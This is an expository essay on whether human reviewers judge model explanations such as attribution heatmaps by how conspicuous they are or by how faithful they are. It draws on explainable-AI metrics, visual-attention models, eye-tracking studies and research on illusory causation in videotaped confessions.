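# Do human reviewers judge model explanations by how conspicuous they are or by how faithful they are?

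## What salience, plausibility and faithfulness mean

Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning concerned with showing people why a model produced a particular output. It is needed mainly for neural networks, whose outputs depend on so many learned numbers that nobody can read the reasons off them. A radiologist who receives a scan labeled "malignant", or a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, has to decide how far to rely on the model's output, and developers often supply an explanation to help. The reviewer sees the input, the output and the explanation, but not the computation that produced the output, so they usually cannot check whether the explanation describes that computation correctly.

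Reviewers must base their opinions of explanations on something they can see. They may favour an explanation because it points to an eye-catching part of the input, because it agrees with what they already believe about the task, or because it is fluent, meaning easy to read or process. An observer can't easily tell these reasons apart, because the reviewer approves in each case.

### Heatmaps, written explanations and two kinds of "saliency map"

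An attribution heatmap colours the parts of an input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of a text, by their supposed influence on the output. A written explanation gives reasons in sentences. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes free-text justifications of an answer from chain-of-thought reasoning, the step-by-step text that a language model writes before its answer.

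Researchers compute heatmaps in several ways. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) ranks pixels by how strongly a small change in each would alter the classifier's score for a class. It approximates the score near a given image $I_0$ by a linear function, $S_c(I) \approx w^\top I + b$, where $w$ is the derivative of the score with respect to the image. A pixel's importance is the absolute value of its entry in $w$. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) covered portions of the image and recorded how the output changed. LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), runs the model on many altered copies of one input and fits a simple model to the results. These methods often disagree about the same output, so any one heatmap is an estimate of what influenced the model and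 can be wrong.

Simonyan and colleagues named their result a "class saliency map", and "saliency map" became a common name for all sorts of heatmaps. Vision scientists already used the term for a map of how conspicuous each region of an image is to a human viewer, an idea that goes back to Koch and Ullman. *Computational modeling of visual salience alteration and its application to eye-movement data* gives the standard example of a red object among many blue ones. *Weighting the factors affecting attention guidance during free viewing and visual search* makes explicit that a purely bottom-up map of this kind uses only the pixels, without even knowledge of object categories.

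A visual salience map predicts where people will look in an image, while an attribution heatmap estimates which parts of the image a classifier used. Neither map contains information about what the other estimates, and for the same photograph they may highlight the same regions or completely different ones. A finding that "users trust saliency maps" is nearly always about attribution heatmaps and provides no evidence about visual attention.

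Even machine learning researchers have not agreed on what heatmaps are for. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes maps that show why a model chose "husky" from maps that show why it chose "husky" over "Shih-tzu". A reviewer who mistakes one kind for the other may misjudge even an accurate map.

### Salience of content and salience of display

*Visual Salience* (Itti, 2007) defines salience as the perceptual quality that makes some items stand out from their neighbours and immediately grab attention. In *Terms of debate* (Liesefeld, Lamy and colleagues, 2024), 21 attention researchers with differing theoretical views tried to agree on their vocabulary. They settled on a more exact definition, local feature contrast, which is how much a stimulus differs from its surroundings in colour, orientation or some other feature.

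Salience in this sense is relative, since a red toy stands out on snow but not in a heap of red toys. It is also a matter of degree, so "more salient than" is safer than "salient". Salience depends on more than how much two features differ. People find a line tilted 18 degrees among vertical lines more easily than a vertical line among lines tilted 18 degrees. Researchers can measure salience by timing how long people take to find an item, by having them match it against a reference item, or by running a computational model. Liesefeld and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether the behavioural methods agree with one another, and that the models often perform unexpectedly on laboratory displays. Experiments on "salient" explanations should therefore report how they established salience.

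Salience drives bottom-up attention, which depends on the stimulus, while top-down attention depends on the viewer's task and knowledge. Someone checking the label "husky" will look at the dog's face even if it is the least conspicuous thing in the picture, so looking at a region is poor evidence that it is salient. The consensus definition also covers only vision. Words can stand out too, as an obscenity does in administrative prose, but attention researchers have not agreed on an equivalent definition for text.

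An explanation adds its own marks to the input, so there are two kinds of salience to distinguish. Content salience is how conspicuous the part of the input that the explanation points to is, such as a toy that is red with or without a heatmap over it. Display salience is how conspicuous the marks themselves are, such as a saturated overlay, a large coloured area, capitals or bold type. A heatmap that puts a bright orange patch on a grey wall has low content salience and high display salience. If reviewers like that heatmap, the remedy is to change the interface, perhaps by using a different colour scale, but no colour scale will help if they like explanations that point to red toys.

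### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, gave the field its standard definitions of faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either without the other. Their example is a text generator that learns from human-written explanations and then justifies each output of a separate model. This training makes the justifications sound right but doesn't tie them to what the separate model did.

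The distinction is older than the paper. Jacovi and Goldberg trace the phrase "faithful interpretability" to 1985 and list several near-synonyms from later work, including fidelity, descriptive accuracy and accountability. Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, had already separated descriptive explanations, which match the model as closely as their form allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some accuracy to suit the user. She worried that if researchers score explanation methods by human approval, they will select methods that fit people's shared biases, and that publication will amplify this selection because only the top-scoring methods are published and imitated. Herman did not discuss visual salience, but a tendency to approve of conspicuous explanations would be one such bias.

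Jacovi and Goldberg's worst case is a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with a convincing explanation and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They also make the stronger claim that people cannot judge faithfulness at all, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. This is a sound rule for scoring explanation methods, but it goes a little too far as a claim about reviewers, because someone who has watched a model handle fifty cases knows something about it without understanding its workings. Still, reviewers cannot observe faithfulness directly. If they prefer faithful explanations, they must be relying on some visible sign that correlates with faithfulness, or on what they have learned from the model's other outputs.

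Faithfulness is a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies what the model does, so it must lose some information, and Jacovi and Goldberg argue for asking whether it is faithful enough for a given use.

### How researchers measure them

The usual test of faithfulness deletes the part of the input that the explanation marks and records how far the model's confidence falls. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, write it as

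$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

where $x$ is the input, $r$ the marked part, $x \setminus r$ the input without it, and $m(\cdot)_j$ the probability that the model assigns to $j$, the class it originally predicted. A large drop suggests that the marked part mattered. A score near zero suggests that it did not, and a negative score means the model grew more confident once the supposed reason was gone. A companion measure, sufficiency, keeps only the marked part: $m(x)_j - m(r)_j$, where a small value is good. For heatmaps with graded colours, DeYoung and colleagues delete the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words in order of importance and average the drops.

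Deleting any words does some damage, so the score needs a baseline. On film reviews, deleting words in random order gave an average drop of 0.058, while deleting the words that LIME ranked highest gave an average drop of 0.187.

Deletion has other weaknesses. A photograph with a grey rectangle in it is unlike anything in the training data, so the model may react to the rectangle rather than to the loss of what it covers. Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) point out in *EvalAttAI* that retraining the model on such images solves this problem but means the researcher is testing a different model. They also found that deletion and the reverse test, insertion, which starts from a blank image and restores the most important pixels, gave contradictory results when used to evaluate heatmap methods.

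Jacovi and Goldberg also describe, without endorsing it, the assumption that different parts of the input contribute independently. If snow and a sledge are each enough to produce the label "husky", deleting just one changes little, although the model depends on both.

Deletion tests are even harder to interpret with large language models. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) note in *From Plausible to Actionable* that such a model may keep predicting a sentiment after every sentiment-bearing word is removed, because it falls back on what it learned in training, and that removing a single comma can sometimes change the answer. Sun advises treating deletion scores as specific diagnostic tests and reading them alongside other properties of the explanation.

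Researchers usually measure plausibility by how much a model's highlights overlap with human ones. For text, annotators highlight the words that support an answer. One measure of overlap is intersection over union, which is the number of words that both the annotator and the model highlighted, divided by the number that either highlighted. For images, researchers often count how many of the pixels marked as important fall inside a region that a person drew around the object.

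Overlap with human highlights is only a loose measure of how convincing people find an explanation. *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022) reports that crowd workers for one of the ERASER datasets were instructed to highlight words that justify the correct answer. Their highlights record how a person would defend that answer, which may differ from what persuades a reviewer looking at a wrong one. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that people justify the same decision differently, and that an expert may spot flaws in an explanation that a layperson accepts. A more important problem for the question of salience is that, if annotators tend to highlight vivid words, a high overlap score partly reflects salience.

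In the ERASER results, the more plausible explanations are sometimes less faithful. On film reviews, heatmaps built from the model's attention weights (internal numbers that set how much each word contributes to the next stage of processing) agreed with human marks better than LIME did, 0.417 against 0.280 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. But LIME scored higher on deletion, 0.187 against 0.129. On a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, LIME scored higher on both measures, with 0.513 against 0.395 for agreement and 0.437 against 0.105 for deletion. If reviewers had preferred LIME's highlights there, we could not have told whether they were responding to plausibility or faithfulness.

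### An invented example

This example and its numbers are invented. A photograph shows a husky against a grey fence, with a strip of snow along the bottom and a bright red toy to one side. A classifier labels it "husky" with a confidence of 0.92. On a grid of 100 squares, the snow, the dog's face and the toy each cover twelve. Three heatmaps each mark a different one of these regions, in the same colour and at the same strength, so their display salience is about equal. A person asked to mark the squares that show the dog is a husky also picks twelve, ten on the face and two on the ears.

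| Region marked | Confidence after deletion | Drop | Overlap with the human mark | Visual salience (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Dog's face | 0.84 | 0.08 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Red toy | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.90 |

The overlap for the face is 10 of the 14 squares that either party marked. By these measures, the snow heatmap is the faithful one, the face heatmap the plausible one and the toy heatmap the salient one.

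The snow example is adapted from a real experiment, in which Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs. Every wolf in the photographs stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier then labelled animals by their background, predicting "wolf" when there was snow.

### What a decisive test has to vary

Reviewers would rate the snow heatmap highest if they judged by faithfulness, the face heatmap if they judged by plausibility, and the toy heatmap if they judged by salience. One photograph would still prove little, because the face is also more conspicuous than the snow (0.40 against 0.15). A preference for the face heatmap over the snow heatmap would therefore fit plausibility and salience equally well. Salience might also influence reviewers without fully determining their ratings. They could dismiss the toy heatmap as absurd and still, between two sensible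 heatmaps, lean towards the one on the more conspicuous region.

An experimenter therefore has to vary each property while holding the others fixed. Salience is the easiest to vary. The experimenter can repaint the toy grey or give the dog an orange collar, then repeat the deletion test, because the edit may also have changed the classifier's behaviour. To vary plausibility, the experimenter can keep the same photograph and change which output is being explained. A heatmap on the toy is an implausible explanation for "husky" but a plausible one for "dog toy", and the toy is equally red in both cases. The experimenter has to measure the deletion score again here too.

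Testing whether reviewers respond to faithfulness requires two classifiers that both output "husky" for the same photograph, one relying on the snow and the other on the face. If reviewers see only that photograph and the same heatmap for each classifier, they have no grounds for rating the two differently, so equal ratings would reveal nothing about attention. A fair test also gives reviewers evidence of what each classifier relies on, such as its outputs for other photographs with and without snow, and checks whether ratings shift towards the faithful heatmap.

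Ordinary photographs do not separate salience, plausibility and faithfulness. Photographers usually put their subject near the middle, in focus, against a contrasting background. The subject is also what the label names, what annotators outline and, quite often, what the classifier depends on. Simonyan and colleagues expected the most influential pixels to lie on the object, and they used their heatmaps to locate objects in a 2013 image-recognition contest. The method succeeded on a little over half of the test images when allowed five guesses per image. When the heatmap, the object and the eye-catching region coincide like this, approval of the heatmap supports every hypothesis about what reviewers judge by. Text has the same problem. The word "dreadful" in a hostile film review is vivid, a person would mark it, and it probably sways the model.

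### What studies ask people to do

Studies use the term "human evaluation" for different measurements. Some ask participants which part of the input mattered most to the model. Their answers, called perceived importance, show what they took from the explanation, and people can badly misread an explanation they admire. Other studies ask participants how much they like an explanation or how convincing they find it. Of the common measures, only these ratings are judgements of the explanation's quality.

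In *HIVE* (2021), a framework for testing visual explanations on people, participants found 60% of the explanations for incorrect predictions convincing. This suggests that people may struggle to catch a model's mistakes by reading its explanations. It does not show that participants believed unfaithful explanations, since an explanation of an incorrect prediction can accurately describe how the model went wrong.

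Trust is an attitude to the model, and a good explanation may lower it. Ribeiro and colleagues showed their wolf classifier's outputs to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Before seeing any heatmaps, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow or background as something it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow. A researcher who scored explanations by the trust they produce would count this one as a failure. The students did accept an explanation that highlighted the background instead of the animal, which is some evidence against the idea that people only want explanations to highlight the expected object. But no group saw a false heatmap, so the experiment cannot show whether students would have believed one just as readily.

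The remaining outcomes measure how well people perform a task. In forward simulation, people see an input and its explanation and predict the model's output. In error detection, they decide whether the output is wrong. Both tasks have correct answers, so it is harder for an explanation to do well on them just by being appealing, but success does not prove that the explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

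## Models of bottom-up attention and what they predict about explanations

Vision scientists have measured conspicuousness since around 1980, and their computer models of it predict where people will look in a picture. If reviewers favour explanations that point to conspicuous content, these models should help predict which ones they will favour. Researchers disagree about how well the models work on ordinary photographs.

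### Pop-out

Some things are easy to find however much clutter surrounds them. Treisman and Gelade (1980), in *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*, timed six people as they searched cards printed with 1, 5, 15 or 30 coloured letters, mostly green Xs and brown Ts. In one condition, people looked for a blue letter or an S, which had a colour or shape that no other letter on the card had. When the target was present, each additional letter added only 3.1 milliseconds to the search. In another, they looked for a green T, which had the same colour as the Xs and the same shape as the brown Ts. When this target was present, each additional letter added 28.7 milliseconds. On the fitted lines, finding the target among 30 letters took about 0.54 seconds in the first condition and 1.26 seconds in the second.

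When a card held no green T, each letter added 67.1 milliseconds to the search, a little over twice as much as when it held one. That is roughly the ratio expected if people check letters one at a time and stop when they reach the target, on average halfway through. Practice did not help much. Two people who completed 13 blocks of trials, 1,664 in all, still searched for the green T letter by letter. Making the colours and shapes easier to tell apart sped up the search nearly threefold, but the time still rose in a straight line with the number of letters.

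Treisman and Gelade concluded that the visual system registers simple features, such as colour and orientation, across the whole scene at once, but needs focused attention to work out which features belong together. An item "pops out" if it has a unique feature, but not if only its combination of features is unique.

Suppose a classifier flags the one mole on a patient's back that is both dark and ragged, among dark round moles and pale ragged ones. If that combination drove the output, a heatmap that marks this mole would be faithful, even though the mole itself does not pop out.

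### From a photograph to a salience map

*A Model of Saliency-Based Visual Attention for Rapid Scene Analysis* (Itti, Koch and Niebur, 1998) describes a program that computes salience from the pixels of a photograph. The program first splits the photograph into three channels. The intensity channel is the average of the red, green and blue values at each pixel, $I = (r+g+b)/3$. The colour channel contrasts red with green and blue with yellow, because neurons in the visual cortex respond to those oppositions. The orientation channel detects edges at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees.

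The program then makes an image pyramid, which is a stack of nine copies at shrinking resolutions. Copy 0 is full size and copy 8 is 256 times smaller in each direction, so one pixel in copy 8 averages over a large part of the photograph. Subtracting a coarse copy from a fine one gives a centre-surround difference. For intensity,

$$\mathcal{I}(c,s) = |I(c) \ominus I(s)|$$

where $c$ is copy 2, 3 or 4, $s$ is three or four steps coarser, and $\ominus$ means enlarging the coarse copy to the size of the fine one and subtracting pixel by pixel. The result is large where a spot differs from its neighbourhood and close to zero in the middle of a uniform area, however bright that area is. There are six pairs of $c$ and $s$. Intensity therefore yields 6 maps, the two colour oppositions yield 12 and the four orientations yield 24, which makes 42.

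Simply adding 42 maps would bury an object that stands out in only a few of them. To prevent this, the program weights each map before adding it. It rescales the map so that its highest peak has a fixed height $M$, works out the mean height $\bar{m}$ of all the other peaks, and multiplies the whole map by $(M-\bar{m})^2$. Here are some invented numbers, with $M$ set to 10:

| Map | Other peaks | Mean of the others | Weight | Highest peak after weighting |
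|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, one red toy | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 64 | 640 |
| Colour, five red toys | 10, 10, 9, 9 | 9.5 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Orientation, a fence with twelve slats | eleven peaks of 9 | 9 | 1 | 10 |

Rescaling gives every map the same highest peak, so a map's weight depends only on how far that peak rises above its other peaks. A single red toy therefore keeps its signal, but adding four equally red toys nearly eliminates the signal from all five.

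The program adds the weighted maps within each channel, applies the same weighting to the three channel maps, and averages them into one salience map. In the next step, called winner-take-all, the simulated neuron at the most salient location reaches its threshold first. The focus of attention, a disc whose radius is a sixth of the picture's shorter side, moves to that location. The program then suppresses the location for 500 to 900 simulated milliseconds, a process vision scientists call inhibition of return, and the focus moves to the next most salient location. In one street photograph, the focus moves first to an orange telephone box.

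Itti and colleagues checked the program against Treisman's results. The program always selected a target with a unique colour, size, intensity or orientation first, however many other items surrounded it. When only the combination of features was unique, the time to reach the target increased linearly with the number of items. They did not compare the program with human eye movements. On ordinary photographs, they observed that most of the locations it selected were on faces, flags, people, buildings or vehicles, which is striking because the program has no information about objects. The result is also ambiguous, because if contrast and objects coincide this often, a person who looks at the telephone box may be responding to either.

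The model is also blind to whatever its authors did not build in, such as motion and closed outlines.

Vision scientists disagree about where the brain computes salience. Itti and colleagues placed it mainly in the parietal cortex. In the late 1990s, Li Zhaoping proposed the primary visual cortex, V1, instead. Neurons in V1 that respond to the same feature suppress each other when they are close together, so the neuron that responds to a unique item escapes suppression and fires most strongly. Her hypothesis correctly predicted that if one item in a display reaches only the right eye and the rest reach only the left, people's gaze jumps to that item, even when they cannot tell that any item is different. Some later data conflict with the hypothesis, but the experiment still shows that salience can direct gaze without the viewer knowing it. Asking reviewers is therefore a poor way to find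 out whether a bright colour influenced them.

### Contrast or meaning

Salience maps predict better than chance where people look in photographs. Researchers disagree about why, because a person who looks only for meaning will often look at high-contrast regions anyway.

Henderson, Hayes and colleagues tried to separate contrast from meaning by building meaning maps, which they describe in *Meaning and Attentional Guidance in Scenes* (2019). They cut each photograph into many overlapping circular patches and had crowd workers rate how meaningful each patch was without seeing the rest of the scene. The averaged ratings form a map in the same format as a salience map. Other people then looked at each whole photograph for 12 seconds. Both maps predicted where these viewers looked, but the maps also overlapped a good deal. Once the researchers removed the overlap statistically, only the meaning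 map still predicted gaze. *Meaning Guides Attention during Real-World Scene Description* (Henderson, Hayes and colleagues, 2018) reports the same pattern for people who describe a scene aloud.

The hardest result for a contrast theory to explain comes from tasks in which meaning was no help. Participants rated a scene's overall brightness or counted its bright patches, yet only meaning made a unique contribution to predicting where they looked. Henderson and colleagues infer that the apparent effects of salience are really effects of meaning.

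Pedziwiatr and colleagues doubt that meaning maps measure meaning. They found that the maps predicted gaze no better than DeepGaze II, a neural network trained on records of where people looked, and argued that the maps pick up the same visual features as the network. Henderson, Hayes and colleagues replied in *Meaning maps capture the density of local semantic features in scenes* (2021) that equal performance does not imply that two methods rely on the same features, which seems right. But both sides agree that meaning maps predict gaze better than a simple model based on colour, luminance and orientation, which is the comparison that matters for explanations. The critics accept this in a later paper, *Semantic object-scene inconsistencies affect eye movements* (2022).

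Murlidaran and Eckstein (2025), in *Eye movements during free viewing to maximize scene understanding*, changed the meaning of scenes while barely changing their salience. They made 18 pairs of photographs that differ in a small detail, such as an object's position or an actor's posture, which alters what is going on. In one pair, a projector matters to the story in the first picture and some clothes matter in the second, but a salience model produces almost the same map for both. People given no task looked at different parts of the scene when its meaning changed. They looked most at people and at the objects whose removal most changed how others described the scene.

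The study also shows that where people look depends on their task. Fifty people viewed the pictures under each of four instructions. Gaze maps from free viewing correlated 0.54 with those from describing the scene, 0.42 with those from counting objects, and 0.32 with those from searching for a particular object. Contrast seems to guide gaze less than other factors do, even in free viewing, and a reviewer, who always has a task, has more reason to ignore it.

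Henderson and colleagues found that meaning guided gaze from the start, and Murlidaran and Eckstein found that the first few looks went mostly to people and to objects that someone in the picture seemed to be holding or looking at. These findings count against the idea that contrast could guide the first moments of looking because bottom-up attention is faster than voluntary attention. *Computational Modelling of Visual Attention* (Itti and Koch, 2001), a review, reports that bottom-up attention takes 25 to 50 milliseconds per item, while a voluntary shift takes 200 milliseconds or more. Even if contrast did guide the first looks, a reviewer who spends ten seconds on an explanation has time for about fifty voluntary shifts.

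### How the classic models fare now

People also tend to look at the middle of a picture, whatever is there. This centre bias can inflate the score of any model whose maps are strongest in the middle. Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026) measured the size of this effect in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*. They recorded the gaze of 49 people on 200 photographs that each contained at least one person. One group described the scene, and the other said what a person in it was paying attention to. Each score below is a percentage of the score that one participant's gaze achieved in predicting another's. The second figure in each cell is the score after controlling for centre bias.

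| Predictor | Describing the scene | Saying what someone attends to |
|---|---|---|
| Itti, Koch and Niebur's model | 42, then 41 | 37, then 35 |
| GBVS, a later salience model | 92, then 21 | 76, then 20 |
| Spectral residual, another salience model | 77, then 72 | 68, then 60 |
| Average gaze on the other 199 pictures | 94, then −3 | 74, then −2 |
| Outlines of the people in the picture | 80, then 72 | 98, then 92 |
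| Attention weights in Molmo, a vision-language model | 94, then 89 | 86, then 78 |

The 1998 model does worse than a map that ignores the picture and marks where people usually look. GBVS appears to do very well, but correcting for centre bias removes most of its success. Its maps correlate 0.93 with the average gaze map.

Spectral residual marks the parts of an image whose fine pattern is unusual for a photograph. It also uses no information about objects, yet in the table it still reaches 60 to 72 per cent of the human score after the correction. Simple image statistics can therefore predict gaze, though the 1998 model does so badly. This doesn't show that the statistics themselves attract viewers' gaze, because the people and objects in photographs have different fine patterns from walls and sky.

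Centre bias does complicate the case for meaning, because Murlidaran and Eckstein used GBVS as their low-level salience model, and a comparison with GBVS may be largely a comparison with centre bias. *Center Bias Does Not Account for the Advantage of Meaning Over Salience* (2020) argues that the advantage of meaning maps has another source. A fairer test would still compare meaning with the strongest low-level model available. The percentages also have a low ceiling, because two participants' gaze maps for the same picture correlated only about 0.25 to 0.27, so no model will predict with much confidence where a particular reviewer will look.

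Predictors that learn from gaze do better than the classic models. In *Semantic Saliency from Multi-Modal Large Language Model Scene Understanding Maps*, Wen, Skaza and colleagues (2026) had several methods each pick one object per photograph, and checked how long people had looked at it. On 40 photographs with 6,720 viewers, people looked longest at the objects picked by DeepGaze IIE, a successor of DeepGaze II. The team's own method, which was not trained on gaze, did about as well, and people looked at its picks for significantly longer than at those of GBVS or the 1998 model. The team's method deletes one object at a time, has a language model describe the scene before and after, and scores the object by how much the description changes. This is close to the deletion test for faithfulness and has the same weakness. Deleting the cake from a birthday party changes the description little,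 because the candles and hats still show that it is a party, so the cake gets a low score.

DeepGaze has learned a great deal about what attracts people's eyes, but it misses changes in what a scene is about. On Murlidaran and Eckstein's pairs, its maps for the two pictures in each pair correlated 0.95, while the human gaze maps correlated 0.25.

A learned gaze predictor is the better tool for guessing where reviewers will look, but the wrong one for testing whether salience affects their judgement. It learned from gaze that reflects contrast, faces, meaning and centre bias together, so the regions it scores highly are often ones that reviewers would also consider relevant. If an experimenter used it to pick "salient" regions and reviewers liked them, the experimenter could not tell whether salience or relevance was the reason. Henderson and colleagues warn of this confusion, noting that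 computer vision researchers call any gaze predictor a saliency model, while vision scientists mostly reserve the term for models built on contrast in basic features.

### Marks that an explanation adds

All of this concerns pictures with nothing drawn on them. A heatmap adds its own colours, and there is better evidence that added marks attract gaze.

Das, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Shifting Focus with HCEye*, showed 27 people 150 web pages for five seconds each and asked them to look as they would while browsing. On each page, the researchers had picked a region that viewers in earlier studies had rarely or never looked at. Some people saw the page unchanged, while others saw that region in a yellow box with a red border, either from the start or after three seconds.

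People looked at the boxed region for nearly twice as long as at the most viewed other region, such as a title or a face, and they explored fewer parts of the page. The researchers boxed regions that earlier viewers had ignored, so the content is unlikely to explain this. A box that appeared after three seconds drew people's gaze 2.9 times faster than one that was there from the start. The box's size, its position and the clutter of the page did not significantly affect whether people noticed it.

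Das and colleagues report a 55.2% rise in looks at the region when the box was there from the start, but in one follow-up test they found no significant difference between a permanent box and none. The results for looking time are therefore safer to rely on.

In some blocks people also counted aloud. They noticed permanent boxes less often when counting backwards from 800 in sevens than when counting up in twos. The counting task made no significant difference to how often they noticed boxes that appeared suddenly. This suggests that a busy reviewer could miss a static bright mark.

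Das and colleagues also tested a gaze predictor on the pages with permanent boxes. Its maps correlated 0.53 with people's gaze after training on web pages without boxes, and training on boxed pages raised this to 0.60. Similarly, a salience map of the bare photograph is probably a poor guide to where reviewers look once a heatmap covers it. An experimenter should run the model on the bare photograph to measure content salience, but on the picture reviewers see, heatmap included, to predict gaze.

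### What stands out in text

Several properties could plausibly make a word conspicuous, and they differ in how much the reader has to understand.

A word's length, capitalisation and position are perceptual features. A long word covers more of the page, and a word in capitals differs in shape from the lower-case words around it. A program like the 1998 model could detect both from a picture of the page without knowing the language. As with red toys, a word in capitals stands out among lower-case words but not among other words in capitals. Position attracts attention partly through habit. Das and colleagues note that people looking at user interfaces favour the top left.

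Rarity and surprisal depend on knowing the language. A rare word is one that seldom occurs at all. Surprisal measures how unexpected a word is in its place:

$$s(w) = -\log_2 P(w \mid \text{the words before it})$$

Suppose that after "The committee approved the", the word "minutes" has a probability of 1/4 and "goose" has a probability of 1/4096. Then "minutes" has a surprisal of 2 bits and "goose" has 12, even though "goose" is not an especially rare word. Surprisal is the closest equivalent in text to local contrast, because it measures how much a word departs from its surroundings. The analogy also suggests counting only how far a word's surprisal exceeds that of its neighbours, because every word in a nonsense poem has high surprisal.

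Emotional words such as "murder" or "dreadful" are conspicuous because of what they mean. They may still attract attention whatever the reader is trying to do, and if so, they fit the definition of salience. But they are also often relevant, as "dreadful" is in a film review.

Surprisal has a practical advantage over most of these properties because it separates salience from fluency. An unexpected word stands out but is harder to read, so if reviewers prefer explanations that highlight unexpected words, fluency is unlikely to be the reason. However, researchers estimate surprisal with a language model, and if they use the model whose output they are explaining, the high-surprisal words may also be the words that changed its answer. Using a different model and checking each highlighted word with a deletion test would be safer.

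The wording of a written explanation can be vivid. "Because of the blood-red toy" and "because of the toy" refer to the same object, so the difference is closer to display salience than to content salience. Experiments on highlighted words have tested how some of these properties affect readers.

### What reviewers should do if salience sways them

The salience hypothesis connects gaze to approval only with the extra assumption that people judge whatever draws their eye to be more important, and so approve of explanations that point to it. Given that assumption, the attention research yields fairly specific predictions.

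1. Take two heatmaps with the same colours, the same deletion score and equally plausible regions. Reviewers should prefer the one on the region with more contrast in the bare photograph.
2. Putting four more red toys in the photograph should cost a heatmap on the first toy most of its advantage. The toy itself has not changed, and neither has its relevance to the label "husky", so prior belief gives no obvious reason for the drop.
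3. Strong overlays should weaken the effect of content salience, because added marks draw gaze away from content that is naturally eye-catching. The effect should be easiest to find when the heatmap sits beside the photograph, or when the explanation is in words.
4. With the marked region held constant, a more vivid overlay should raise approval. So should an overlay that appears after a delay, and so should a colour that is absent from the photograph. Orange marks should do more on a grey wall than on a sunset.
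5. Distraction should reduce the effect of static marks and leave the effect of sudden ones about the same.

The first two predictions concern content salience, the third concerns how content and display salience interact, and the rest concern display salience. I expect the content effects to be small at best, because contrast is a poor predictor of where people look when they have a task, and I think display effects are more likely.

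The fourth prediction needs a careful test because in most heatmaps a stronger colour means a stronger influence on the output, so a reviewer who takes a deep orange patch to be important may be reading the legend correctly. The experimenter has to change the colour scale while keeping the stated values the same, for instance by printing the numbers beside the patches. If approval still rises with the brighter scale, display salience is a good explanation, since the colours don't affect what drove the classifier.

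None of the gaze studies tests the extra assumption. Das and colleagues did not ask anyone to judge anything, and the salience models have no output that corresponds to belief. Looking longer at something might even make a reviewer more critical of it. A bright patch on the toy draws the reviewer's attention to it, and they may well then notice that a toy is a bad reason to call an animal a husky. Eye-tracking data would look much the same whether a reviewer stared at the toy because it seemed convincing or because it seemed wrong. Support for the assumption has to come from other work, chiefly experiments on whether people treat conspicuous things as causes.

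## Experiments on whether people treat conspicuous things as causes

A heatmap that marks the snow implies that the snow caused the classifier to output "husky". If people tend to see conspicuous things as causes, they may believe this more readily when the marked region stands out. Psychologists have studied this tendency since the 1970s, mostly by having people watch other people. They call it illusory causation, which means overestimating how much something caused an outcome because it is noticeable.

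### Seats and camera angles

Taylor and Fiske gave the first systematic demonstration with people in *Point of View and Perceptions of Causality* (1975). They seated observers in different places around two people having a casual conversation, then asked how much each person had influenced it. Where an observer sat could not have changed who influenced the conversation, but observers gave more credit to whichever person they were facing, according to Lassiter, Munhall and colleagues (2005) in *Attributional Complexity and the Camera Perspective Bias in Videotaped Confessions*.

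Daniel Lassiter, a psychologist at Ohio University, applied the idea to videotaped police confessions, where jurors must decide whether the suspect spoke freely or the detective forced the confession. In 1986 he and Irvine showed people a mock confession from one of three angles. People judged it least coerced when the camera faced the suspect, more coerced when it showed both men equally, and most coerced when it faced the detective.

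For *Criminal Confessions on Videotape*, Lassiter, Munhall and colleagues (2001) re-enacted part of the interrogation of Bradley Page, a student convicted of killing his girlfriend after a confession that many experts consider coerced. Two cameras filmed the same 30-minute performance. One showed the suspect from the front and only the back of the detective, and the other showed both from the side. Each of 138 students watched one version and rated how voluntary the confession was on three nine-point scales. The three ratings averaged a total of 19.01 out of 27 for the suspect-focused tape and 17.14 for the other. The difference is 0.35 standard deviations, so a random viewer of the suspect-focused tape would rate the confession as more voluntary than a random viewer of the other tape about 60% of the time.

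The camera angle changed whom these students held responsible for the confession, but it did not significantly change how truthful and believable they rated it (14.18 against 14.55). The lack of effect on belief may not be general. In a Swedish experiment, 96 adults watched a journalist's interview with a suspect, and those who saw only the suspect judged his confession more reliable.

Camera angle also affects verdicts. When 91 other students watched the Page tapes for the 2005 paper, 64% of those who saw the suspect-focused version called the confession voluntary, compared with 45% of those who saw both men equally. Among viewers of the two versions, 96% and 83% respectively gave guilty verdicts. Lassiter and colleagues had expected people who enjoy working out complicated causes of behaviour to resist the bias, but found no sign of this. The suspect-focused tape raised the share of these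 people who called the confession voluntary from 52% to 85%. Among the rest, the share rose from 35% to 46%, although the difference between the groups was not significant.

In Lassiter's earlier experiments, people who listened to an audiotape or read a transcript gave judgements similar to those of people who saw both men equally. This suggests that the suspect-focused camera angle is the misleading one, which comparing the two angles alone could not show.

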